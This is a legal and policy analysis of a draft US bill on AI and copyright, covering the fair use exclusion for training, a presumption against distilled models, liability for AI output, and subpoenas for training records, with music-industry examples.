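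The clause would therefore probably not apply to past training, though the label gives copyright owners an argument in California. *Ratha v. Rubicon Resources LLC* (2026), from WLF, a legal foundation that filed a brief in the case, complains that the judges dropped the old exception but moved the same analysis to a later step. The Supreme Court received a filing in the case in July 2026 and could still change the test.

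If the clause applies only to the future, copyright owners would have to litigate earlier training under the four fair use factors. The exclusion would cover new copying even if the model was old. For example, a developer that fine-tuned an existing model on stored songs a month after the effective date would normally make new copies of them. Running the old model would not be covered. Under this clause, established companies could therefore keep the benefit of their unlicensed training, while newcomers would have to pay for theirs. Every developer would also have a reason to finish its training runs in the 180 days after enactment.

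Congress could settle the matter by stating how far back the clause applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation* (2026) explains that the Constitution gives Congress much more freedom to pass retroactive civil laws than criminal ones. A law that reaches back only a year or two rarely causes serious problems. The Ninth Circuit has upheld one that reached back seven years, but the Supreme Court struck down a tax on a 12-year-old transaction. Developers could argue that applying the clause many years back was irrational or took their property without compensation. Congress could not reopen final judgments in any event, so authors who had already lost for good could not revive their cases under the new rule.

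### The arguments over the exclusion

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, supports the draft because it would protect creators from unlicensed training. In a statement published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in April 2026, the RIAA also says courts "have made clear" that the law requires this protection. But judges had ruled both ways by then, so the labels still had reason to support section 1501.

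Their better argument is that copyright owners have little bargaining power if AI companies may use their work for free. David Israelite, who heads the National Music Publishers' Association, says in the same collection of statements that the draft would "allow space for market-based solutions to develop". Universal's and Warner's agreements with AI music companies show that such a market can exist even while the law is uncertain.

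Critics reply that licensing works for a few record companies but will not work for the whole internet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that developers would need a license for any copyrighted material in their training data, and calls this "flatly incompatible" with a thriving AI industry. In *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, describes licensing each work separately as practically impossible when the data runs to exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and expects the cost to shut out startups.

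Neither organization estimates the cost, but the objection is strong for language models. The maker of a chatbot would have to find the owners of billions of web pages, many of whom have never licensed anything. Licensing is easier for the maker of a song generator because three groups control a large share of commercial recordings. A few contracts with them, plus others for the compositions, could cover much of the market.

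Collective licensing could lower the cost. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider it, though the framework otherwise opposes legislating on AI training. Blackburn dropped her own plan for collective licensing. Compulsory licenses would also solve the problem of finding every owner. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes compulsory licenses because it believes they would put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones.

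Most critics raise fears of foreign competition. CCIA points out that Japan, Singapore, Israel and the European Union have exceptions for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) or similar legal grounds for AI training, and warns that developers may move to more permissive countries. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says China is collecting data and sharing it with its researchers while American labs report a shortage. The Trump administration told a federal judge that a "narrow" approach to fair use would undermine national security (Whitford, 2026, *Trump administration escalates AI training defense with US court statement*).

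US copyright law generally does not apply to copies made abroad. If a company trained a model in Singapore and brought back only the weights, section 1501 would not cover the training copies it made there. American songwriters might then get no payment, and the country would lose the training work.

Mike O'Neill, who heads the music licensing organization BMI, rejects the idea that the country must choose between leading in AI and protecting creators. He offers no evidence, but some exists. Foreign copyright exceptions also have limits. The EU, for example, lets owners opt out of commercial data mining. American developers have also kept building leading models while facing more than 150 copyright suits. But the certainty of a ban would give them a stronger reason to move abroad than the risk of losing in court, so their record does not show what they would do under section 1501.

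Libraries and researchers object for reasons that have little to do with AI companies. Techdirt's *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* explains that their work relies on court rulings that allowed Google and its library partners to copy books to build a searchable database. Digital Scholarship quotes Rachael Samberg, Timothy Vollmer and Samantha Teremi of the UC Berkeley Library, who argue that scholars would have to leave out contemporary culture if they could train AI only on public domain works.

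The university's researchers would have to train their genre classifier on American recordings from 1925 or earlier, or pay for newer ones. The free recordings would not include the 1927 sessions in Bristol, Tennessee, that launched the Carter Family and Jimmie Rodgers. Klosek and McColgan write in *Public Policy Briefing* that the Re:Create Coalition, which includes the Association of Research Libraries, opposes the draft.

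University lawyers would be unlikely to approve a musicology department's project on the grounds that no record label would bother to sue, though a defender of the clause might make that argument. Congress could answer most of the objection by exempting noncommercial research or by limiting the exclusion to generative models, as in Title XIII. Either change would do the labels little harm, since their complaint is about systems that compete with their music. In their statements, supporters do not explain why the rule should also cover classifiers and spam filters.

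Supporters and critics also disagree about whether Congress should act now. The Authors Guild praises the draft for its "clarity and legal certainty", and writers and developers would both benefit from knowing the rule before spending years in court. Perlmutter told the senators that fair use seems to be handling AI training and that amending section 107 looks "potentially premature". She suggested that uncertainty even helps by encouraging owners and developers to negotiate licenses. However, uncertainty is harder on songwriters waiting to be paid than on record companies with legal departments.

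Copyright owners have not been consistent on this point. In a March 2026 statement, the head of the Copyright Alliance (2026) applauded the draft's provisions on training, which include the bright-line rule in Section 1501. He also agreed with the White House that judges should decide fair use, and recalled that the Supreme Court considers "bright-line rules" inappropriate.

Complete Music Update's *Copyright Alliance welcomes separate AI documents published by White House and Congress* (2026) suggests that copyright owners would prefer Blackburn's rule but, with the administration against them, would rather stay in court than risk an amendment that favors AI companies. The two positions are also legally compatible, because the Supreme Court's remark in the 2 Live Crew case was about the current statute, which Congress is free to rewrite.

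The Constitution limits Congress's freedom to narrow fair use. In 2003 the Supreme Court described fair use as one of the safeguards that reconcile copyright with free speech, and said copyright laws need no further First Amendment review as long as Congress leaves the "traditional contours" of copyright alone. Developers could argue that excluding AI training from fair use alters those contours. The government could answer that fair use would survive for every other purpose, and that people could still quote, parody and criticize songs.

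Cato's final objection is that only major studios gain from aggressive copyright enforcement, because most creators do not register their works and those who do usually cannot afford to sue. Registration is an obstacle because an American owner must normally register a work before suing over it, and one who registers too late cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees. Section 1501 would not change these rules.

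Removing AI training from fair use would make some suits cheaper because copyright owners would no longer need an economist to measure the harm to the market. Authors can also lower their costs by suing together, as they did against Anthropic. The Nashville Songwriters Association International supports the draft, but the copyright owner, who may not be the songwriter, would have the first claim to any damages or license fee.

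## Liability for distilled models and AI output

The fair use exclusion applies to developers who copy protected works. A developer can avoid copying any songs through distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the output of an existing one (the teacher). The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used a teacher with 671 billion weights to train students with as few as 1.5 billion, according to Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. Paragraph (3) of the draft's new section 107(b) covers models made this way. Paragraph (4) covers what AI generates, and section 1502 adds rules for derivative works made with AI.

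### The presumption about distilled models

The text from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office applies to any AI created "in whole or in part through inference, distillation, or similar processes". A developer that mixed even a little AI-generated text into its training data would seem to be covered. The law would treat such a model as incorporating the copyrighted materials used to create it unless the developer proved one of two things:

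- it developed the model "exclusively using authorized materials"; or
- no copyrighted expression from the teacher's training data is "embedded in or reproducible by" the student.

Copyright owners normally have to prove copying, but here the developer would have to disprove it with clear and convincing evidence. Such evidence must show that the developer's account is highly probable, though it can fall short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. In most civil cases, including copyright suits, a party only has to show that its account is more likely than not. The owner would still have to show that their song was among the materials used.

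The March summary from Senator Blackburn's office doesn't mention this rule, which is probably meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by training models abroad. Without it, a company could train a teacher model on unlicensed songs in a country where that is legal, distill it in Tennessee, and truthfully tell a court that it had copied no songs in the United States.

The wording leaves some doubt about whose training materials count. Paragraph (3) refers to materials used in training "the AI", which grammatically means the student. A student's training materials are the teacher's outputs, which often have no copyright because no human wrote them, so on that reading the presumption would have little effect. But the exception for expression that didn't carry over refers to "the source AI training data", so a court would probably conclude that the rule concerns the works used to train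 the teacher.

### A small firm and a teacher it cannot inspect

Suppose a five-person Nashville firm pays for access to a large language model, has it write 200,000 verses with comments on their rhymes, and uses this output to train a small model that helps songwriters. The provider keeps the large model's training data secret. A songwriter whose lyrics were in that data sues the firm.

The firm could argue that it used only authorized materials, since it paid for every verse. That argument would fail if the provider's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its output, as many providers' terms do. It would also fail if "authorized materials" includes the works used to train the teacher model, which is the more likely reading given the rule's purpose. The firm would then have to prove that everything the provider trained on was licensed or free to use, and because of the word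 "exclusively", a single unlicensed web page could defeat its defense.

The law firm Latham & Watkins advises that developers would need to audit where their training data came from if the draft's fair use exclusion became law (*Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation*, 2026). The Nashville firm can't audit the teacher model's training data because it has never seen it, and only copyright owners can request Title XIII's subpoenas. During the lawsuit, the firm could ask the court to order the provider to hand over its records, but any unlicensed works listed there would only strengthen the songwriter's case. The safest course would be to use a teacher model whose provider guarantees that it trained only on licensed or public domain works.

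### What memorization research can prove

The firm's other option is to prove that no protected expression carried over. To test whether a model has memorized a passage, researchers use extraction, which usually means giving the model the start of the passage and checking whether it continues with the original text.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced one book it was trained on but not another. Given a short piece of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model produced essentially all of the book. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. A similar procedure was tried with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the suit against Meta. The model wrote new text about the main character instead of reproducing the novel.

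Extracting a passage shows that the model memorized it, but failing to extract it doesn't rule out memorization, because another prompt or a newer method might succeed. Lemley and Cooper report that newer methods keep finding material that older ones missed. Testing is also slow. Cooper's team used more than a year of graphics processor time to test Llama models on about 0.1 percent of the books in one collection, Books3. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take about a thousand years of processor time, and Books3 is only a small fraction of Llama's training data. The Nashville firm also has no list of works to test.

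Borkar and colleagues, several of them at Meta, studied how much memorized text a student model picks up from its teacher. They trained a large teacher on a million passages of web text. They then trained two copies of a smaller model, one directly on the same passages and the other, the student, to imitate the teacher on them. They gave each model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. The teacher did this for 0.33 percent of the passages, the directly trained model for 0.17 percent, and the student for 0.07 percent. Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the directly trained model had not, the student memorized only 18.

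The student in that experiment learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, while the firm, as a paying customer, may see only the finished text. Borkar and colleagues found that training on finished text passed on 2.7 times as many of the passages that only the teacher had memorized as training on the probabilities did. But their student also trained on the original passages, while the firm's model would be trained on the songwriter's lyrics only if the teacher repeated them.

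These results suggest that the presumption in paragraph (3) is mostly untrue, since student models inherit little of what their teachers memorize. But they wouldn't qualify the firm for the exception, which requires that no copyrighted expression carried over at all, because a rate of 0.07 percent is still about 700 passages in a million.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that extracting a text from a model doesn't necessarily mean the model contained a copy of it. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a recognizable image appears only after a separate system interprets the signals. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction needs no separate system because the model itself writes the text. Lemley and Cooper have the better argument when a short prompt yields a whole novel. Their conclusion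 also carries some weight because it is unwelcome to AI companies, which Lemley has represented in copyright suits.

Even so, they think a model contains a copy in the legal sense only if someone can extract the work fairly easily. The draft has no such limit. A passage that appears once in thousands of attempts probably wouldn't count as a copy under current law, but it would still be "reproducible" under paragraph (3).

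### What "deemed to incorporate" would lead to

Paragraph (3) is titled "Derivative Model Liability", but its text provides no remedy and doesn't declare that a distilled model infringes copyright. A copyright owner would still have to show that someone violated one of the exclusive rights in section 106. The owner could argue that the model is an unauthorized derivative work or that it contains an unauthorized copy.

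Courts have been unreceptive to the derivative work theory, because judges have generally required a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original, and a model's file of numbers doesn't resemble a song. Judge Chhabria called the theory "nonsensical" in 2023, early in the Kadrey case. No American court has decided whether a model can contain a copy. According to Lemley and Cooper, a Munich court held in November 2025 that a model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a ruling now under appeal, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. A judge applying paragraph (3) would probably treat the student model as containing a copy, because otherwise the presumption would have no effect.

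Liability would be greatest for models with downloadable weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers makes a limited number of copies, but one that publishes the weights also distributes them, and everyone who downloads the file makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper see no policy reason to treat open models more harshly but think that a strict application of copyright law would do so. Statutory damages wouldn't rise with each download, since a court makes one award per work against a given infringer, but a copyright owner could bring separate claims against the people who downloaded the model. Paragraph (3) requires "the developer" to supply the proof, so a recording studio that had downloaded the model would depend on evidence from a company that might be abroad and have no interest in the case.

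The rule also covers models made outside the United States. If a firm in Singapore distilled a model there, anyone who downloaded it in Nashville would make a copy in the United States. The presumption wouldn't apply to a Singapore model trained directly on pirated songs, even though that model is more likely than a distilled one to have memorized them.

People who download a model only to run it could still argue fair use. Lemley and Cooper also suggest that courts might treat a copy that nobody can practically extract as too trivial to infringe, although that would extend current law. If these defenses failed, a court could award damages, forbid further use of the model, or order its destruction. The New York Times has requested destruction in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Removing one song from a finished model is very difficult and may be impossible.

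Congress could narrow the rule by applying the presumption only after a copyright owner shows that the student model can produce a recognizable part of their work. That would catch a company using distillation to hide its copying, and it would spare the Nashville firm from having to prove what wasn't in data it can't see.

### Output that "derives from" copyrighted works

Under paragraph (4), AI infringes copyright when it generates content that "reproduces or derives from copyrighted works". To win an infringement case today, an owner must prove that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the work's protected parts. In a 1946 case against the songwriter Cole Porter, an appeals court asked whether he had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners". A chord progression that hundreds of country songs share isn't protected, so using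 it doesn't infringe.

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the draft never defines "derives from". Everything a language model writes derives from its training data in some sense, so the clause could make nearly every major model illegal. In May 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed a claim under current law by the country musician Tony Justice that Udio's output consisted of unauthorized derivative works. Justice hadn't made specific allegations, and the judge gave him 30 days to add them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit by musician Justice*, 2026). In a parallel suit, another judge let independent artists pursue their copyright claims against Suno, including one based on derivative works, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026).

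Under paragraph (4), Justice could argue that he no longer needs to identify a particular song that resembles his. Udio would reply that "derives from" refers only to derivative works, which have to be substantially similar to the original. Udio's reading is more sensible, but the text offers some support for Justice's. Section 1502 uses the term "derivative work", and courts usually assume that Congress means different things when it uses different words. A judge might also ask why Congress added paragraph (4) if it only repeats existing law.

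The two readings differ on whether imitating a style would infringe. Copyright doesn't protect style, so a user can now ask for a honky-tonk song that sounds like the 1990s, as long as the result doesn't copy anyone's melody or words. This would remain legal on the narrow reading, but on the broad one the song would infringe because the model learned the style from protected recordings. Udio could point out that the draft leaves in place section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which denies protection to ideas and methods. Senator Blackburn's office quotes ASCRL, an organization that collects royalties for illustrators and photographers, as saying that creators "must have control" over how AI systems use their works. The broad reading would extend that control beyond copies and adaptations to new works that resemble theirs only in style, which human artists can make without permission.

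Paragraph (4) also omits the word "unauthorized", which appears in the exclusion for training. The omission looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the paragraph would make a songwriter an infringer for asking AI to rearrange her own song. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading, because a copyright owner can't infringe her own rights and a license is a defense to infringement.

The loss of fair use is a more realistic worry. A fan who pastes the lyrics of a Spanish song into a translation program to find out what they mean has a good fair use defense today, even though the translation plainly derives from the lyrics. Section 107 would still provide that fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", but its paragraph (4) would provide that such output "constitutes infringement". Courts often let a specific rule override a general one, which favors the song's owner. The fan could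 answer that paragraph (2) expressly states that unauthorized training is not fair use, while paragraph (4) contains no such words. That is a good reason to think the defense would survive, but a court would have to decide.

Paragraph (4) also doesn't specify who commits the infringement. A court can't order a model to pay damages, so the copyright owner would have to sue the user, the developer or both. Under current law, the person who causes the copying is directly liable, and courts can hold others responsible for contributing to it or for profiting from copying they could have stopped. A user who asks for the full lyrics of a hit song has a weak excuse. A songwriter who unknowingly receives a melody that the model memorized from an obscure record is more sympathetic, but innocence is not a defense to infringement, and she could be sued if she released the song.

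In 2026, the Supreme Court limited contributory liability for internet providers, a decision included in Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). The ruling may make it easier for AI developers to avoid responsibility for what users do, but a song generator does far more than provide an internet connection because it produces the infringing song itself. Copyright owners would probably argue that paragraph (4) makes developers directly liable, since they operate the AI that generates the songs. If Congress wants developers to be directly liable, it should state that in the text.

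### Derivative works made with AI

Section 1502 would add subsection (c) to section 103 of the Copyright Act. A derivative work that AI generates without permission from the owner of the original would be "deemed an infringing work", and nobody could claim or register copyright in it.

The ban on registration would change little for works made entirely by AI, because US copyright already requires a human author. The Congressional Research Service links the question of authorship to the Constitution, which lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors". The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, the lower courts agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026, according to *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026). Section 1502 would also clarify that a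 work can infringe someone else's copyright even if it has no human author and so can't be copyrighted itself.

Works that people and AI make together raise harder questions. Section 103(a) now denies protection only to "any part of the work in which such material has been used unlawfully". When Congress wrote this provision in 1976, it gave the example of a poetry anthology that includes one poem without permission. The anthology's owner keeps the copyright in the rest. But an unauthorized translation of a novel gets no protection, because all of it uses the novel.

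Suppose a songwriter writes a song's verses and chorus and has AI compose the bridge. If the bridge resembles no existing song, section 1502 wouldn't apply, and she could register the verses and chorus under the Copyright Office's current practice by excluding the bridge. If the bridge reworks another writer's melody, she would lose protection for the bridge under section 103(a) and could be liable for infringement, but she would keep her copyright in the verses and chorus.

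Section 1502 might do her more harm. It provides that nothing in the new subsection permits "the registration of works that incorporate infringing AI-generated derivative material". Read literally, this only prevents people from using the subsection as a basis for registration. It doesn't forbid registration, because the right to register comes from elsewhere in the Copyright Act. The Copyright Office might nevertheless read it as an instruction to refuse the whole song. She would then normally be unable to sue someone who copied her chorus until she had replaced the bridge and registered the new version. Even if the office had already registered the song, the person who copied her chorus could try to get the registration thrown out because of the bridge.

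Parody is a harder case because parodists rarely get permission. Acuff-Rose had refused 2 Live Crew permission before the group released its version of "Oh, Pretty Woman". If a parody is fair use, its author hasn't used the original unlawfully, so section 103(a) doesn't bar copyright in the parody. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the copyright in a stage parody of the film *Point Break* on that basis, although the parody's author had no license from the film's owners.

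The only test in section 1502 is whether the owner authorized the work. On a literal reading, if a comedian had AI write a parody of a country hit, the result would be an infringing work, even if the same words would be fair use had she written them herself. She could argue that section 107 still protects fair use and that courts should avoid a reading that restricts free speech. The song's owner would reply that section 107 overrides the exclusive rights in section 106 but doesn't mention section 103. Title XII's exceptions for parody of a person wouldn't help her because they apply only to the right in voice and likeness.

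The draft also doesn't specify how much of the work AI has to produce. If the comedian wrote every joke and used AI only for the backing vocals, a judge would have to decide whether AI had "generated, synthesized, or produced" the parody. Congress could avoid most of these problems by replacing "without the authorization of the copyright owner" with "unlawfully", the word section 103(a) already uses.

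## Subpoenas for training records

To use the draft's rule on training, a songwriter must show that a developer copied her songs, but she usually has no way to see what the developer trained on. Federal courts expect a plaintiff to state facts that make her claim plausible before she can demand the defendant's records through discovery, so she may not have enough evidence to get that far. The writers who sued Meta could name one pirated collection, Books3, because Meta had listed it in a research paper on its first Llama model, but few developers now publish lists of their training data.

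Title XIII, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners subpoena training records before they sue. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), a one-page summary from the act's Senate sponsors, argues that owners have "no reliable way" to find out whether AI companies used their works, and that small creators have the most trouble.

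### From declaration to disclosure

The draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office would let the "legal or beneficial owner" of a copyright, or anyone authorized to act for the owner, request a subpoena. A beneficial owner is typically someone who transferred the copyright in return for royalties, so a songwriter could make a request even if her publisher now holds the rights. She wouldn't need to register the song first, although she would normally have to do so before suing.

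To get a developer's training records, a musician would file a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration with the clerk of any federal trial court. The declaration would state her "subjective good faith belief" that the developer had used at least part of one of her works to train a generative model. She would also swear that she wanted the records to find out whether it had, and that she would use them only to protect her rights. "Subjective" means that the belief must be honest but doesn't have to be reasonable. She might base it on a generated song that resembles hers, or just on the developer's admission that it downloaded from YouTube, where her recordings are available.

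If the paperwork is in order, the court clerk "shall expeditiously issue" the subpoena without a judge's review. The developer must then "expeditiously" disclose copies of the works it used, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" those works. The draft doesn't set a deadline in days. Copyright owners can request this information only about their own works.

A copyright owner would have to keep the records she received confidential unless she had "proper authorization or consent". The text doesn't specify whose consent she needs or what happens if she breaks the rule. Read literally, the rule could stop her from showing the records to her co-writer or attaching them to a complaint. A judge would probably let her file them under seal, since the subpoena is meant to help her enforce her rights.

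A judge would get involved only if one side asked. Title XIII applies the federal rules for document subpoenas. Under those rules, the developer can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a request that is unduly burdensome or would expose a trade secret, and the owner can ask a judge to enforce one the developer has ignored. The judge could also penalize an owner who made a request in bad faith, under a federal rule that limits penalties to what is needed to deter similar conduct. That rule normally gives people 21 days to withdraw an improper filing, so an owner might avoid a penalty by dropping the request.

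### Which developers would have to answer

A developer is a person, company, or state or local agency that designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a generative model and also takes part in or supervises the training or the selection of training data. Fine-tuning someone else's model counts as substantial modification if it materially changes how the model works. The definition excludes noncommercial end users. It has no exemption for small companies or universities, but a university's genre classifier would fall outside Title XIII because it doesn't generate anything.

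The definition mentions a "third party training dataset curator", but its two conditions seem to exclude an organization that only compiles datasets and has no model of its own. That would be a considerable gap, since the compiler may know better than anyone which songs are in the dataset.

The five-person firm that trained its songwriting model on a larger model's output would count as a developer. It could disclose only the verses it had bought, so a songwriter would need a second subpoena, for the larger model's provider, to find out what that model was trained on.

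### Twelve songs and a refusal

Suppose a songwriter owns 12 songs and registered each one before a developer began training a song generator. The training happens after both Title XIII and the fair use exclusion take effect. She names all 12 songs in a subpoena, the developer refuses to answer, and she sues.

The refusal would create a rebuttable presumption that the developer "made copies of the copyrighted work". The presumption covers only copying, so under current law the developer could still argue fair use. For this reason, the law firm AGG's *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle* calls the TRAIN Act's teeth "quite dull". Section 1501 would remove fair use as a defense for unauthorized training, so the developer would have to show that it had a license or hadn't copied the songs.

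Title XIII presumes copying, but section 1501 applies only to copying for training, so the developer could say that it copied the songs for another purpose and claim fair use. It would have to prove this, probably with the records it had refused to hand over.

The presumption is also weaker than the one for distilled models, which a developer can overcome only with clear and convincing evidence. Under the ordinary federal rule, the party facing a presumption has to produce some evidence against it, and the plaintiff still has to persuade the court. An engineer's testimony that the 12 songs were never in the dataset might be enough to rebut the presumption. But by then the songwriter would already be suing and could demand the records in discovery.

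The presumption is a mild penalty for a developer that trained on her songs, because an honest answer would have proved the same thing. Refusing to answer also forces her to hire a lawyer and hides where the developer got the files. The presumption puts more pressure on a developer that didn't use the songs, since a truthful answer would end the matter. Courts can hold people in contempt for ignoring a subpoena, and that threat would be a stronger incentive to answer. But Title XIII applies the usual penalties "[u]nless otherwise provided", and a developer could argue that the presumption replaces them.

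If she won, she could choose statutory damages instead of proving her losses. Section 504(c), reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, sets the amounts per work, regardless of how many copies the developer made. The last column shows the total if the court treated all 12 songs as one album.

| Level of award | Per work | 12 separate songs | One album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum if the developer proves it had no reason to know it was infringing | $200 | $2,400 | $200 |
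| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $9,000 | $750 |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $360,000 | $30,000 |
| Maximum for willful infringement | $150,000 | $1.8 million | $150,000 |

The album column matters because section 504(c) counts all the parts of a compilation as one work when setting statutory damages. In 2010 a federal appeals court in New York applied that rule to the songs on an album. Some other courts count each song separately if it has its own economic value. When the works are independent, the court must award at least the minimum for each, according to a congressional report on GovInfo.

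The judge or jury would choose an amount within the range. To get more than $30,000 a song, the songwriter would have to prove that the developer knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Refusing a subpoena wouldn't prove that by itself. To qualify for statutory damages, she would also need to have registered the song before the infringement began, a condition set out in Revision Legal's *Statutory Damages Under Copyright Law*. Otherwise, she would need to have registered it within three months after it was first published.

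A federal copyright suit can easily cost more than $9,000. The court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, but it doesn't have to, so a developer might reasonably expect that a songwriter with 12 songs would never sue. It couldn't expect the same of a large record company. Universal and Sony's second suit against Suno covers 60,202 recordings. If each counted as a separate work, the ordinary minimum damages would be about $45 million, and the maximum for willful infringement would be about $9 billion.

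### The bill's history in Congress

Welch introduced the first version of the TRAIN Act in the U.S. Senate in November 2024. It covered any "developer or deployer", which would have included a company that only offered its customers someone else's model. It had no duty of confidentiality, no penalty for requests made in bad faith, and no separate clause limiting copyright owners to requests about their own works. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

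Welch introduced a new Senate bill of the same name on 24 July 2025, this time with Blackburn, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Adam Schiff as cosponsors. It dropped deployers and added the three safeguards. Blackburn copied its operative text into Title XIII. Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the same text in the House in January 2026. *Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training*, from Dean's office, lists supporters including the RIAA, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Nashville Songwriters Association International.

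Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both bills as "Introduced" in August. In late November, Giella included the TRAIN Act among the proposals awaiting the next Congress, where its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

In a commentary for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Jiaxin Chen warned that President Trump might veto the bill because his administration opposes burdensome AI regulation. But the White House's specific objection to copyright legislation is that Congress should leave fair use to the courts. A subpoena wouldn't change the fair use test, so the TRAIN Act on its own conflicts less with the administration's position than Title XV does.

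### The subpoena for internet piracy

The sponsors modeled the procedure on Section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify someone who has posted infringing material online. Title XII has a similar subpoena for identifying people who upload digital replicas.

To use section 512(h), an owner must identify the infringing material and give the internet company enough information to find it, while Title XIII requires only a belief. A developer subpoenaed under Title XIII would hand over evidence against itself, whereas an internet company subpoenaed under section 512(h) reveals a customer's name.

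Organized copyright owners can use such subpoenas heavily, as the record industry did in the early 2000s. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc.* (2003), the RIAA had obtained names from internet providers and had sent letters to and sued several hundred people who shared music files. Verizon refused to identify two of its subscribers, one of whom had offered about 800 files. The court sided with Verizon because section 512(h) covers only companies that store the infringing material, and Verizon had only transmitted it. The film company Capstone Studios also lost when it sought the names of 29 customers of the internet provider Cox in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers* (2025).

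Verizon also argued that a court has no power to issue a subpoena when no lawsuit is pending, because the Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes. The trial judge rejected this, and the appeals court didn't decide it. A developer could raise the same argument against Title XIII.

Law professor Eric Goldman criticizes section 512(h) in *Court Orders Unmasking Subpoena of Alleged Infringers* (2021) because the clerk has no discretion and internet companies usually comply automatically. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC* (2025), one customer in the Cox case did object, saying that his Wi-Fi had been unsecured. Goldman's concern applies less to Title XIII because an AI developer would be protecting itself and would usually have lawyers to do it, whereas an internet company has little reason to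 fight for a customer.

### Laws that require disclosure without a request

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to publish a summary of their training data before anyone asks for it. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers don't have to list individual works. OpenAI's summary, for example, names broad sources such as public material and data from partnerships.

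A songwriter couldn't learn from such a summary whether a model had trained on her songs, but it might give her grounds for the belief she would have to swear to under Title XIII. Both laws could apply, since Title XIII has no clause overriding state disclosure laws.

Elon Musk's xAI is challenging AB 2013. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. A trial judge refused to block the law in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by the end of the month. The argument about rivals would be weaker against Title XIII, because the developer would disclose information privately and only about the requester's works.

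Other proposals would require lists of works. California legislators were still considering one such bill, AB 412, in June 2026. In Congress, Schiff and Republican Senator John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act in February. Developers would have to file a notice of the copyrighted works they had used, at least 30 days before releasing a model commercially, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026). The notice would go to the Copyright Office, and owners could sue if a developer failed to file one. The notices would help a songwriter who doesn't know which developer to suspect, but developers would have to work out who owns everything in their datasets.

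Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers that task practically impossible. In an article against AB 412 on Techdirt's *ai training* page, he points out that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works and that a poem on a message board may not show who owns it. Title XIII avoids most of this problem because the owner comes forward and the developer only has to look for that owner's works.

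### Secrecy, mass requests and missing records

Looking for one owner's works can still be hard. In the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, lawyers and experts for the newspapers reported spending more than 150 hours searching the training data in November 2024 alone. Software can find copies of a recording by computing an identifier from the sound, but it often misses another singer's version of the same composition. Text searches can miss lyrics that fans posted with wrong words or no title. A developer could build a searchable index and reuse it for every request. OpenAI could afford this, but it would be a large expense for a startup. Title XIII doesn't require the owner to supply a copy of the song to search for, though adding that requirement would burden songwriters very little.

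Chen raises the problem of trade secrets, since developers keep their datasets and processing methods private. A request about one songwriter's 12 titles would reveal very little, but a publisher or licensing organization acting for hundreds of thousands of songs could piece together much of a music dataset, even if it never shared the results. The declaration also refers to "training material", which the draft defines to include annotations, and these could reveal how the developer prepared its data. A judge could restrict such a request if the developer objected. Congress could reduce the risk in advance by letting developers answer yes or no for each work.

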